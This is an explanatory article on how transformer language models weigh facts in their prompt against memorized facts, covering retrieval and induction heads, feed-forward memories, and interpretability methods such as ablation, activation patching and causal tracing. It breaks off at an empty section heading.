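# How language models choose between the text in front of them and the facts they have memorized

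## How a language model can answer from its context or from its memory

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When someone asks it a factual question, the answer can come from the context, which is the text in the prompt, such as a passage that the user pasted or a search tool fetched. The answer can also come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, which store many facts about the world. When the two agree, it makes little difference which one supplied the answer.

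Suppose a prompt states "The capital of France is London" and then asks for the capital of France. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) base their experiments in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* on prompts like this. London is the context answer, which the text in the prompt states or implies. Paris is the memory answer, which the model gives from its weights when it gets the question without any text. Many papers call this the "parametric answer". A knowledge conflict occurs when the text in a prompt supports a different answer from the memorized one.

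Neither answer is right in every situation. "London" is faithful to the context but false, because context faithfulness is how well the supplied text supports an output, whether or not that text is true. The text can also be the better source. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave the model LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many there were. It still answered "Two", which was correct before 2022. Sometimes both kinds of answer are needed for the same text. Minder and colleagues imagine a user who pastes in an opinion article. The model should keep to the article when the user asks for its main argument, but it needs to use memorized knowledge when the user then asks what critics would object to, because an opinion piece can state misleading claims with great authority.

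### From the prompt to the next token

The models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, and the running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

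A layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in one line:

hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + fᵢˡ

Here hᵢˡ is the residual stream at position i after layer l, aᵢˡ is what the layer's attention heads add, and fᵢˡ is what its feed-forward layer adds. The feed-forward layer runs after the heads, so its input includes their output.

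Attention heads move information between positions. Without them the model could not answer "London" at all, since that word sits several tokens back from the place where the answer has to appear. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. The head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position up to and including it. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales it, and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to one. These weights, Aᵢⱼ, settle where the head attends. What it then writes at position i is

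Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ W

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and W is a matrix that training has fixed for this head. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two steps are separable. Two heads may both attend to the word "London", and one of them may write a vector that raises the score of "London" as the next token while the other records only that the text has mentioned a city. Heads that bring the relevant part of the context into the answer in this way go by the name of retrieval heads.

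The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, and its only information about the rest of the prompt is what the attention heads have already moved to that position. Its output is a weighted sum of stored vectors, Σᵤ nᵤ wᵤ. Each neuron u responds to some pattern in the residual stream, and the strength of its response, nᵤ, is the weight on its vector wᵤ. The layer can make "Paris" a more likely output even when the prompt never mentions Paris, and a good part of factual recall depends on feed-forward layers.

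After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If London's logit is 1 higher than Paris's, London is about 2.7 times as probable, and if it is 3 higher, about 20 times.

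Because the final vector is a sum, so are the logits. Leaving aside a normalization step, the gap between the logits for London and Paris is exactly the sum of one contribution from each head, one from each feed-forward layer, and one from the original token vector. A researcher can therefore list which heads pushed toward London on a given prompt and which toward Paris. The list covers only direct contributions, so if a head in layer 5 writes something that a feed-forward layer turns into "Paris" fifteen layers later, that contribution is listed under the feed-forward layer.

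### Reading activations and changing them

Activations are the vectors that a model computes while it runs. Some research tools only read them, and others change them so that researchers can see the effect on the answer. Both require access to the model's internals, so nearly all of this work uses models whose weights anyone can download.

The simplest way to read an activation is to apply the unembedding early, a technique called the "logit lens". Researchers take the residual stream after, say, layer 15 and compute the logits as if the remaining layers did not exist. On the London/Paris prompt, this gives a score for each city at every layer, and Paris might be ahead in the middle of the network and London at the end. That would show the order in which the two answers become visible, but not which component put them there. In some models the lens fails to produce plausible tokens, so researchers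 train a correction for each layer.

Researchers use linear probes to look for properties that are not themselves tokens. They record activations on many conflict prompts, label each one by whether the model then gave the context answer or the memory answer, and fit a simple classifier to separate the two groups. They then test the classifier on held-out prompts. If it correctly predicts "London" before the model produces the first word of its answer, the activations contain information about the outcome.

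As Ferrando and colleagues point out, an accurate probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels but gives no evidence that the model relies on the signal. Suppose the prompts that the model answered from the text also happened to be the short ones. The probe could then succeed by detecting prompt length, even if length played no part in the model's choice. Testing whether the model uses the information that a probe detects requires an intervention on the model.

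Ablation, the bluntest intervention, sets the output of a single head to zero. The experimenter then runs the London/Paris prompt again and compares the probability of "London" before and after. If the probability falls, the head supported "London" on this prompt. But the head may never output zero in normal use, and that alone can make the model behave oddly, so many experimenters substitute the head's average output over a set of prompts. A head that matters can also appear to have no effect, because later components sometimes make up for a missing one, which Ferrando and colleagues discuss as self-repair.

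Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different prompt, to test more precisely what the activation carries. Minder and colleagues tell the model to answer from the text and run it on two prompts, one stating that the capital of France is London and the other that it is Rome. They copy the attention output at the last token from the London run into the Rome run. If the answer changes from Rome to London, the copied activation carried the context answer. To locate the memory answer, they tell the model to ignore the text, ask about France in one run and Italy in the other, and check whether the patch changes the answer from Rome to Paris. A patch can reveal only what differs between the two runs, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. A pair of prompts that differ only in the instruction isolates the choice between sources.

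The last tool adds a vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compute the vector v by averaging activations over many bare questions and subtracting the average over the same questions with a false passage in front. Adding a positive multiple of v should move the answer toward Paris, and adding a negative multiple should move it toward London. If it does, shifting the activations along v is enough to change the choice. This would not show that the model makes the choice along v when nobody intervenes, and Lou and colleagues regard their vector as a way to control the model, not a full account of the mechanism.

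### Test sets and scoring

Experiments on knowledge conflicts often use the same few collections of prompts. The percentages below are from Lou and colleagues. They show how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model, answered the prompts in each collection without any intervention.

| Test set | How it creates the conflict | Context answer only | Memory answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
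| NQ-Swap | Takes a passage that answers a question and swaps the answer for another of the same type, so that a season of *Chicago Fire* has 775 episodes | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| MacNoise | Alters a retrieved passage so that it supports a replacement answer, such as a wrong name for the first Nobel laureate in physics | 27.3% | 46.1% |
| ParaConflict | Puts a false sentence or a whole false paragraph before a simple fact, such as the sport an athlete plays | 81.4% | 15.8% |
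| CounterFact | States an altered fact in a short phrase, such as a wrong citizenship, and has the model complete the original statement | 60.0% | 35.7% |
| MemoTrap | Asks for a well-known saying with an unusual last word: "Absence makes the heart grow", to end in "heavy" | 30.0% | 66.7% |

The first column of figures is the context-following rate, the share of conflict prompts on which the model gives the context answer. Lou and colleagues first discard every question that the model gets wrong without the passage, because otherwise a reply of "London" might only mean that the model had never learned the answer "Paris". They then search the first 256 tokens of each reply for the two answers, ignoring capitals, articles and most punctuation. A reply that contains both answers, or neither, counts toward neither rate but stays in the total, so the rows do not add up to 100.

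Under this scoring, "The text says London, but the capital of France is Paris" counts as a failure to follow the context, though it is arguably the best possible reply. When Lou and colleagues had another language model label 100 replies from each of four sets, the overall proportions came close to those from string matching. The largest gap was on MacNoise, where string matching found both answers in 1% of replies and the labeling model found both in 8%. Other groups score by exact match or by word overlap with the expected answer, so rates from different papers can't be compared directly.

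The way false text is written strongly affects how often a model still gives the true answer. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) distinguish two forms in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, the source of ParaConflict. A substitution conflict swaps one name in a short sentence, as in the London example. A coherent conflict is a fluent passage that argues for the false answer with supporting detail. They tested Gemma-2b, a small model without instruction training, on capital cities. It gave the true capital 94.1% of the time with no false text, 15.1% after one false sentence and 1.1% after a coherent passage. The averages over six kinds of fact were 78.1%, 11.3% and 0.2%.

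These prompts make copying easy, because the false sentence has the same wording as the one the model must complete. On the longer passages of NQ-Swap, the instruction-trained Llama model in the table followed the text only about half the time. No single figure describes how strongly language models favor their context, and a method that works on one kind of conflict still needs to be tested on the others.

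### Context-aware decoding

One way to raise the context-following rate leaves the inside of the model alone, and it serves as the standard baseline for methods that do not. Shi and colleagues introduced it under the name context-aware decoding. The model runs twice for each token, once on the full prompt and once on the question without the text, and the next token comes from

softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | text, question) − α · logit(y | question)]

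where y is a candidate token. Put differently, each token keeps its ordinary logit and gains α times the amount by which the text raised it. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding.

In a made-up example with only two candidates, Paris has a logit of 5.5 and London 5.0 when the prompt includes the false sentence, and Paris has 7.0 and London 1.0 when it doesn't. With the false sentence in the prompt, ordinary decoding favors Paris by 62% to 38%. With α = 1, London gets 2 × 5.0 − 1.0 = 9.0 and Paris gets 2 × 5.5 − 7.0 = 4.0, which raises London's probability to more than 99%. Any α above about 0.09 would put London ahead.

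The same formula can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the text correctly says that Paris, the capital of France, lies on the Seine. "Paris" scores 8.0 with the text and 7.0 without it, while "Seine" scores 6.5 and 1.0. Ordinary decoding correctly picks "Paris". At α = 1, "Paris" gets 9.0 and "Seine" gets 12.0, because the formula adds most to the words whose scores the text raised most, and "Paris" already scored high without the text.

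Shi and colleagues set α = 1 for conflicts between context and memory and reported large gains on the models of the time. LLaMA-30B rose from 9.6% to 37.7% exact matches on NQ-Swap and from 25.8% to 50.6% on MemoTrap. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters already scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap and rose only to 77.1%, while its score on the unaltered questions fell by three points.

Results for newer models look more like those for FLAN-T5. Lee, Park and Lim (*Two Views, Two Strengths*, 2026) retested the method on six instruction-trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradict the memorized fact and lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where the models got 7.1% of the answers wrong that they had previously gotten right. Doubling α increased the loss on ordinary passages to 7.7 points.

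In their analysis, part of the problem is that removing the text also removes the instruction to use it, so a single α has to scale two different effects. They instead contrast the full prompt with two other versions, one that reverses the instruction and one that contains an unrelated passage, and give each contrast its own strength. This kept most of the gain on contradicting passages (7.2 points), added 0.8 points on ordinary ones, and roughly halved the share of broken answers, to 3.7%.

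## Attention heads that copy answers from the context

Unlike context-aware decoding, methods that change a model's internal computation require researchers to identify which components copy the answer from the context. Attention heads do this, but a model like Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, and most have other functions.

### Induction heads

The best-understood copying mechanism completes repeated patterns. If token B follows token A in a text and A appears again later, the mechanism makes B more likely as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers do this together. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the residual stream at B also records that A came before. The second head, called the induction head, is in a later layer. From the second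 A, it attends to B's position, because that position records A as the previous token, and its output raises B's logit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a single layer could not do this because B and the second A start out with no information in common.

The prompt "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is" fits this mechanism almost perfectly. "London" follows the first "is", so when the model reaches the second "is", an induction head can attend to "London" and raise its logit. It would do the same for "Rome" or a nonsense word, because it copies whatever followed the first "is". This may partly explain why, in Li and colleagues' test, one false sentence was enough to stop Gemma-2b from giving most of the capitals it knew.

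To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues show a model the same sequence of random tokens twice, so that memorized phrases can't help. In the second copy, an induction head must attend from each token to the one that followed its first occurrence, and its output must raise that following token's logit. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) measures this attention, averages it over the second copy, and counts heads that score above 0.3 as induction heads. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 of them at a sequence length of 128.

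Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most of the improvement in a model's predictions from earlier to later tokens in a prompt. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. Their evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large models with feed-forward layers. Later ablations in 12 models, reported in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, indicate that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depends mainly on function-vector heads instead, especially in the larger models. The activations of these heads encode which task the examples demonstrate.

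Copying a word and working out the task therefore seem to depend on partly different heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) further divides the heads that work out the task into those that recognize it and those that learn it from the examples. The recognition heads and the induction heads stay largely the same across datasets, while the learning heads vary a lot. In three Llama models, ablating the 3% of heads most involved in recognizing a sentiment task brought accuracy on three other datasets close to zero. So an ablation can make a model fail at answering questions about a text without removing any head that copies from it.

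Induction heads as first described copy one token at a time, but many names take several tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words, which they call concept induction heads. They put a multi-token name into a repeated random sequence and used activation patching to find heads that raised the probability of the name's second token before the model had written the first. A head that does this presumably carries the whole name. When the next word is "windowpane", which the model splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attend to "window", while concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the meaning of the complete word is available.

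When the token heads in Llama-2-7B were ablated, the model could no longer copy nonsense sequences but could still translate a list of words. Ablating the concept heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but didn't affect its copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either kind of head is enough to copy them. Two other models behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear. When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token heads and had Llama-2-7B repeat a sentence, it paraphrased, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropping the phrase "not without pleasure". An answer can follow the text without repeating it word for word, so a search for verbatim copying could miss the heads responsible.

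### Retrieval heads and the needle test

A user's document may be tens of thousands of tokens long, and a question about it seldom repeats the words right before the answer. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a needle-in-a-haystack test to search for the heads that copy in this setting. The test hides one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In the paper's main example, the needle says that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

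They check every head at each token of the answer. A head gets credit for a token if its strongest attention falls inside the needle and the token at that position is the one the model is writing. The retrieval score of head h is

|gₕ| / |k|

where k is the needle and gₕ is the set of needle tokens for which the head got credit. With a needle of 10 tokens, a head that gets credit for nine scores 0.9. Only the strongest attention counts, so a head that puts 40% of its attention on the right word and 45% on the first token of the prompt gets no credit for that word.

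Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Their summary says that fewer than 5% of heads qualify, but their detailed figures for models from four families range from about 3% to 6%. Fewer than 1% of heads scored above 0.5, and between 45% and 73% never copied a needle token.

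The same heads keep this role when developers train a model further. Retrieval scores in Qwen1.5-14B correlated at 0.87 with those in its chat version, and scores in Llama-2-7B correlated at 0.84 with those in a version trained on much longer texts. The correlation between model families was close to zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, because there is no reason to expect head 12 in a layer of one model to correspond to head 12 in another.

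Masking these heads disrupts copying. In the long-text version of Llama-2-7B, accuracy on the needle test was 63.6% with the top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7% with 20 random heads masked. As Wu and colleagues masked more heads, the model first left out parts of the needle, mentioning the sandwich without the park, and then gave fluent but invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the model invented answers, the remaining retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the prompt.

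They then masked heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct and tested it on other tasks. On questions about recent news articles, which the model could answer only from the text, its F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) was between 55 and 57 with no heads masked or with random heads masked. It fell to 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked and 32.3 with 100. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K (school math problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge).

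| Task | No masking | 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with written reasoning | 45.1 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, with written reasoning | 43.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads matter little for answers from memory but do matter for written reasoning, because each step has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps. In one failure, the model with its retrieval heads masked made up a price for a pair of pants even though the problem stated it. Most of the evidence about memory comes from MMLU, since the model could barely solve GSM8K without reasoning even before any heads were masked. On GSM8K with reasoning, masking 100 random heads also removed more than half of the accuracy, so part of the collapse from masking retrieval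 heads is general damage. The needle test uses only facts the model can't know, so a high retrieval score shows that a head copies when the model has no competing answer in memory, but not what it does when the prompt contradicts a memorized fact.

### Why different detectors find different heads

The retrieval score has become a common starting point, including for work on optimizing the heads themselves, such as *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026). But it credits a head only for attending to the very word the model is writing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score heads by their attention from the question to the relevant passage:

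(1/|q|) Σₜ Σ_d Aₕ(t→d)

Here t runs over the tokens of the question q, d runs over the tokens of the relevant passages, and Aₕ(t→d) is head h's attention from t to d. If the four tokens of a question give the relevant passage 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of their attention, the head scores 0.25. Computing this score requires a label for which passage is relevant, but no generated answer. Zhang and colleagues used 70 examples from LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. Its irrelevant passages are more plausible distractors than the filler text in a needle-in-a-haystack test.

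In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 by the original score. Among the top 64 of each, 32 overlapped. Two random sets of 32 would share about one head, and two random sets of 64 about four, so the methods find some of the same heads, but each finds many that the other misses. Pruning the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Pruning the 32 original heads did much less damage, even though they had been chosen using the needle test.

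The query-focused heads are also useful for search. Zhang and colleagues ranked the passages of a long input by how much attention 16 of these heads gave them. On CLIPPER, a set of claims to check against whole books, the top five passages included 97.0% of the relevant ones, compared with 90.0% for a good separate retrieval model. Zhang and colleagues had selected the heads using chat histories, so the ranking also worked on a different kind of text.

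A third detection method selects mostly different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top eight heads in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) include none of the top eight from the needle test and three of the top eight query-focused heads. The contrastive heads also lie in lower layers. Some heads may locate the passage and later ones copy from it, so that pruning the first group leaves the second unable to find what to copy. That would explain why query-focused heads matter so much even for literal copying, though the pruning results don't establish it.

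Heads that match tokens miss evidence that shares no token with the question. *HeadMem* (2026) uses retrieval heads to decide which 2,048 tokens of a long text to keep for later questions. In Llama, these heads behave much like induction heads, with an average induction score of 0.195 compared with 0.023 for the other heads. They look up the question's tokens in the text. In one task, the answer depends on a chain of five statements, and only the first contains the value in the question. *HeadMem* never selected all five. When the experimenters forced it to include them, Llama's score on texts of 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8.

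### Scoring heads by what they write

Both the original score and the query-focused score measure where a head attends, which Elhage and colleagues pointed out is separate from what it writes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a text that connects a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing that favors "Yuki". Another puts only 8% there but substantially raises the score of "Yuki". A detector based on attention ranks the first head higher, even though the second contributes more to the answer.

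Their method, logit-contribution scoring, computes how much a head's output from each position j adds to the logit of the correct answer:

φⱼ = Aⱼ · (xⱼ W · u)

Aⱼ is the attention to position j, xⱼ W is what the head writes from that position, and u is the answer token's vector in the unembedding matrix. The method adds up φⱼ over the needle and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the other text. In a made-up example, a needle of 10 tokens contributes 1.3 in total and the 1,000 other tokens contribute 5.0, so the score is 1.3 − 5.0 × 10/1,000 = 1.25. The subtraction removes heads that favor the answer token wherever they attend.

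Gema and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle may share no words. They ablated selected heads by replacing each one's query vector with its average, then measured how well the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones using ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before ablation. Ablating the top five heads by logit contribution lowered the score to 0.321, and ablating the top 50 lowered it to 0.000. Ablating the top 50 heads by the original retrieval score lowered it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

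The model still matched cities to countries, answered popular factual questions and did simple sums about as well as before the heads were removed, so the score of zero does not mean it had stopped working. The method picks heads for raising the correct answer's logit, so removing them has to lower it. To test whether this alone explained the result, Gema and colleagues ablated other heads that also raise this logit strongly but do so from text outside the needle, and the results stayed near the baseline. It therefore matters where in the text a head draws its contribution from, and the selected heads are largely separate from whatever the model needs to recall a fact.

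Ablating the logit-contribution heads also lowered accuracy on tasks that were not used to select them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires keeping track of an object through a story. Results for other models were less consistent. Across six models and these two tasks, ablating the logit-contribution heads caused the largest drop in 6 of 12 cases. On MuSiQue, ablating the original retrieval heads caused a larger drop in the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models.

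Part of the method's success comes from the subtraction. When Gema and colleagues kept the subtraction but replaced φ with attention, ablating 50 heads still lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention version worked better, as ablating 20 of its heads lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the logit version. The ranking of individual heads is also unreliable. On Qwen3-8B, only two of the top ten heads were also in the top ten by activation patching, so the evidence is stronger for the heads as a group than for any single one.

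The difference between attending and writing also appears in models that process images. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks the heads of four such models on both abilities, and the two top-100 lists share only 35 to 47 heads.

### Heads that are active only for some words

All of these methods average over many prompts. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead applied the original criterion at each token separately, using random identifier strings as needles. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met the criterion at a typical step, but 238 different heads met it at least once during the test. The fixed top 20 therefore leaves out most of the heads that ever copy.

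Masking the heads active at each step lowered accuracy on the needle test far more than masking an equal number from the fixed list. Part of this gap follows from the procedure. Lin and colleagues let the model choose a token, masked the heads whose strongest attention had fallen on that token in the needle, and had the model choose again. A fixed list, by contrast, always includes some heads that are idle at that step. Still, the model could not easily replace the masked heads. As they masked more of the active heads, an average of 4.5 to 7 heads from the fixed top 20 took over, yet accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were masked.

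On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one passage, Lin and colleagues used five heads to choose which parts of the text the model could see. Llama-3.1-8B got 45.6% exact matches when the heads were chosen again at each step, compared with 39.8% for five fixed heads. The fixed heads did better in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, 42.8% to 38.4%. In three other models the difference was under two points, so a fixed list often works about as well in practice.

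### Whether tasks and models share the same heads

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested whether different tasks rely on the same heads. If they don't, anyone who wants to control copying has to find the heads again for each kind of question. The tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and eight tasks, each of which involved extracting a different kind of fact from companies' annual reports. The researchers found the query-focused heads for one task, ablated them, and measured accuracy on all eight. Within a model, this lowered accuracy broadly across tasks, which suggests that the tasks share a pool of heads. Restoring the heads' original outputs recovered much of the lost probability of the right answer, and in some cases nearly all of it. Restoring random heads or other heads in the same layers did not have this effect.

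However, the damage one task's heads did in one model was a poor predictor of the damage in another (R² between 0.02 and 0.15, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Which tasks collapsed was more consistent across models (R² between 0.18 and 0.59). A list of heads may therefore serve several tasks in one model, and probably in its chat version too, given Wu and colleagues' correlations, but a model from another family needs its own list.

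Reading text from images draws on some of the same heads. In one of the Qwen vision-language models tested in *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026), ablating 27 retrieval heads cut the score for reading formulas from 0.970 to 0.528. Ablating the 27 heads most active in reading formulas cut recall on a text retrieval test from 1.000 to 0.339, while ablating the 27 most active in reading plain text cut it only to 0.967. Ablating 20 heads from any of these lists had no effect on recall, so an experiment limited to 20 heads would have missed retrieval's dependence on the reading heads.

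### Retrieval during step-by-step reasoning

Current models often write their reasoning before they answer, which gives them several chances to retrieve information from the text. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, had models count records scattered through a long passage, with and without written reasoning. Without reasoning, median accuracy on 1,000-token passages fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

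When the model has to answer at once, its retrieval heads spread their attention over all the records from a single position. When it reasons, it lists the records one by one, and just before each item some heads attend mainly to the record it is about to list. In one example from Qwen3-8B, about 90% of the attention that a single head gave to records went to the next one on the list.

When Qwen3-8B was partway through the list, Shan and colleagues ablated 128 of these heads, about 11% of all its attention heads. This raised the rate at which the model failed to produce the correct next item by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 points for random heads in the same layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, ablating just six heads raised the failure rate by 80 points, compared with 6.7 for random heads. Long texts are still difficult when the model lists items, because every lookup has to succeed. If each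 lookup failed independently 2% of the time, a list of 20 records would be complete only about 67% of the time.

The models take the final count from the list they write in their reasoning. When Shan and colleagues kept this written reasoning fixed and erased the model's internal representations of the original records, accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they erased the representations of the reasoning instead, accuracy fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. A model that skipped a record while writing the list would therefore probably get the total wrong, even though the record was still in the prompt.

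## Layers that recall stored facts, and what happens when they are turned down

When the prompt doesn't contain "Paris", attention heads can't copy it, so the answer depends largely on the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Turning these layers down should therefore weaken the memorized answer, and the model might then give the answer from the prompt more often.

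### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The standard account of how these layers store information comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each neuron u has a key vector kᵤ, and the better the input x matches this key, the more weight the neuron's stored vector wᵤ, called its value, gets in the layer's output:

FF(x) = Σᵤ f(x · kᵤ) wᵤ

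In the model they studied, f sets negative matches to zero. A neuron whose key matches text about France might have a value that raises the logits of "Paris" and "French".

To find out what the keys match, the researchers sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of text that activated each neuron most strongly, and found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the texts often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value favored most was the actual next word of the neuron's top text up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower ten layers, the rate was close to zero.

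A single neuron seldom determines a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. Switching off one "Paris" neuron is therefore unlikely to stop the layer from promoting that token. Researchers still use the key-value description. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these neurons with the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into readable parts.

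### How the model recalls "Paris"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word is "Apple".

In their account, a model completes "The capital of France is" in three steps. First, the early and middle feed-forward layers add facts about France to the residual stream at the word "France". Next, information about the relation, "capital", moves to the last position. Finally, upper-layer attention heads at the last position attend to "France" and write "Paris".

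They tested the first step by using the logit lens to list the top 50 tokens at the last word of the subject. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the listed tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, compared with about 4% of those listed from the average of the subject's input vectors in GPT-2. Setting ten consecutive early feed-forward layers to zero at this position reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

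To test the other two steps, they stopped the last position from attending to parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last position before the subject does.

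In GPT-2, the attention output at the last position had the final answer as its top token in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward output. When attention produced the answer, the same token ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. The attention heads therefore pick out one fact from many. Some heads also store facts, since in 30% of these cases a head's weights mapped the subject directly to the answer.

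### Whether all models recall facts this way

An earlier experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 had already pointed to feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated it on 17 models. The method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. The experimenter runs the prompt normally, then runs it again with noise added to the input vectors for "France", which makes "Paris" less likely. In a third run, also with noise, the experimenter restores one activation from the normal run. The indirect effect of that activation is

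P(Paris | noise, activation restored) − P(Paris | noise)

In a made-up example, noise lowers the probability of "Paris" from 80% to 10%, and restoring one layer's feed-forward output at "France" raises it to 35%, an indirect effect of 0.25.

In most GPT and LLaMA models, Choe and colleagues found the largest effects in early feed-forward layers, as Meng's group had. In Qwen models, early attention layers also had large effects. Zeroing five consecutive attention layers at the subject's last token sharply reduced the number of relevant words the model produced. Choe and colleagues conclude that in Qwen models, attention contributes more to recall than feed-forward layers do.

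Another of their tests gave a different result. They restored the normal state at the subject but kept the noisy output of selected layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this removed 84% of the effect when the selected layers were feed-forward and only 8% when they were attention. They argue that information can take another route around a blocked attention layer. Early attention also has to combine the pieces of a name that spans several tokens, so blocking it could prevent recall even if the fact is stored elsewhere. The results support a role for attention in Qwen but don't show that its feed-forward layers are unimportant. The differences don't follow model families neatly either, since LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention when layers were zeroed.

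Locating a fact doesn't show how to change it, either. Geva, Bastings and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Peter Hase and colleagues, who changed a model's stored facts by editing weights outside the layers where these methods locate the facts.

### What makes a memorized answer harder to override

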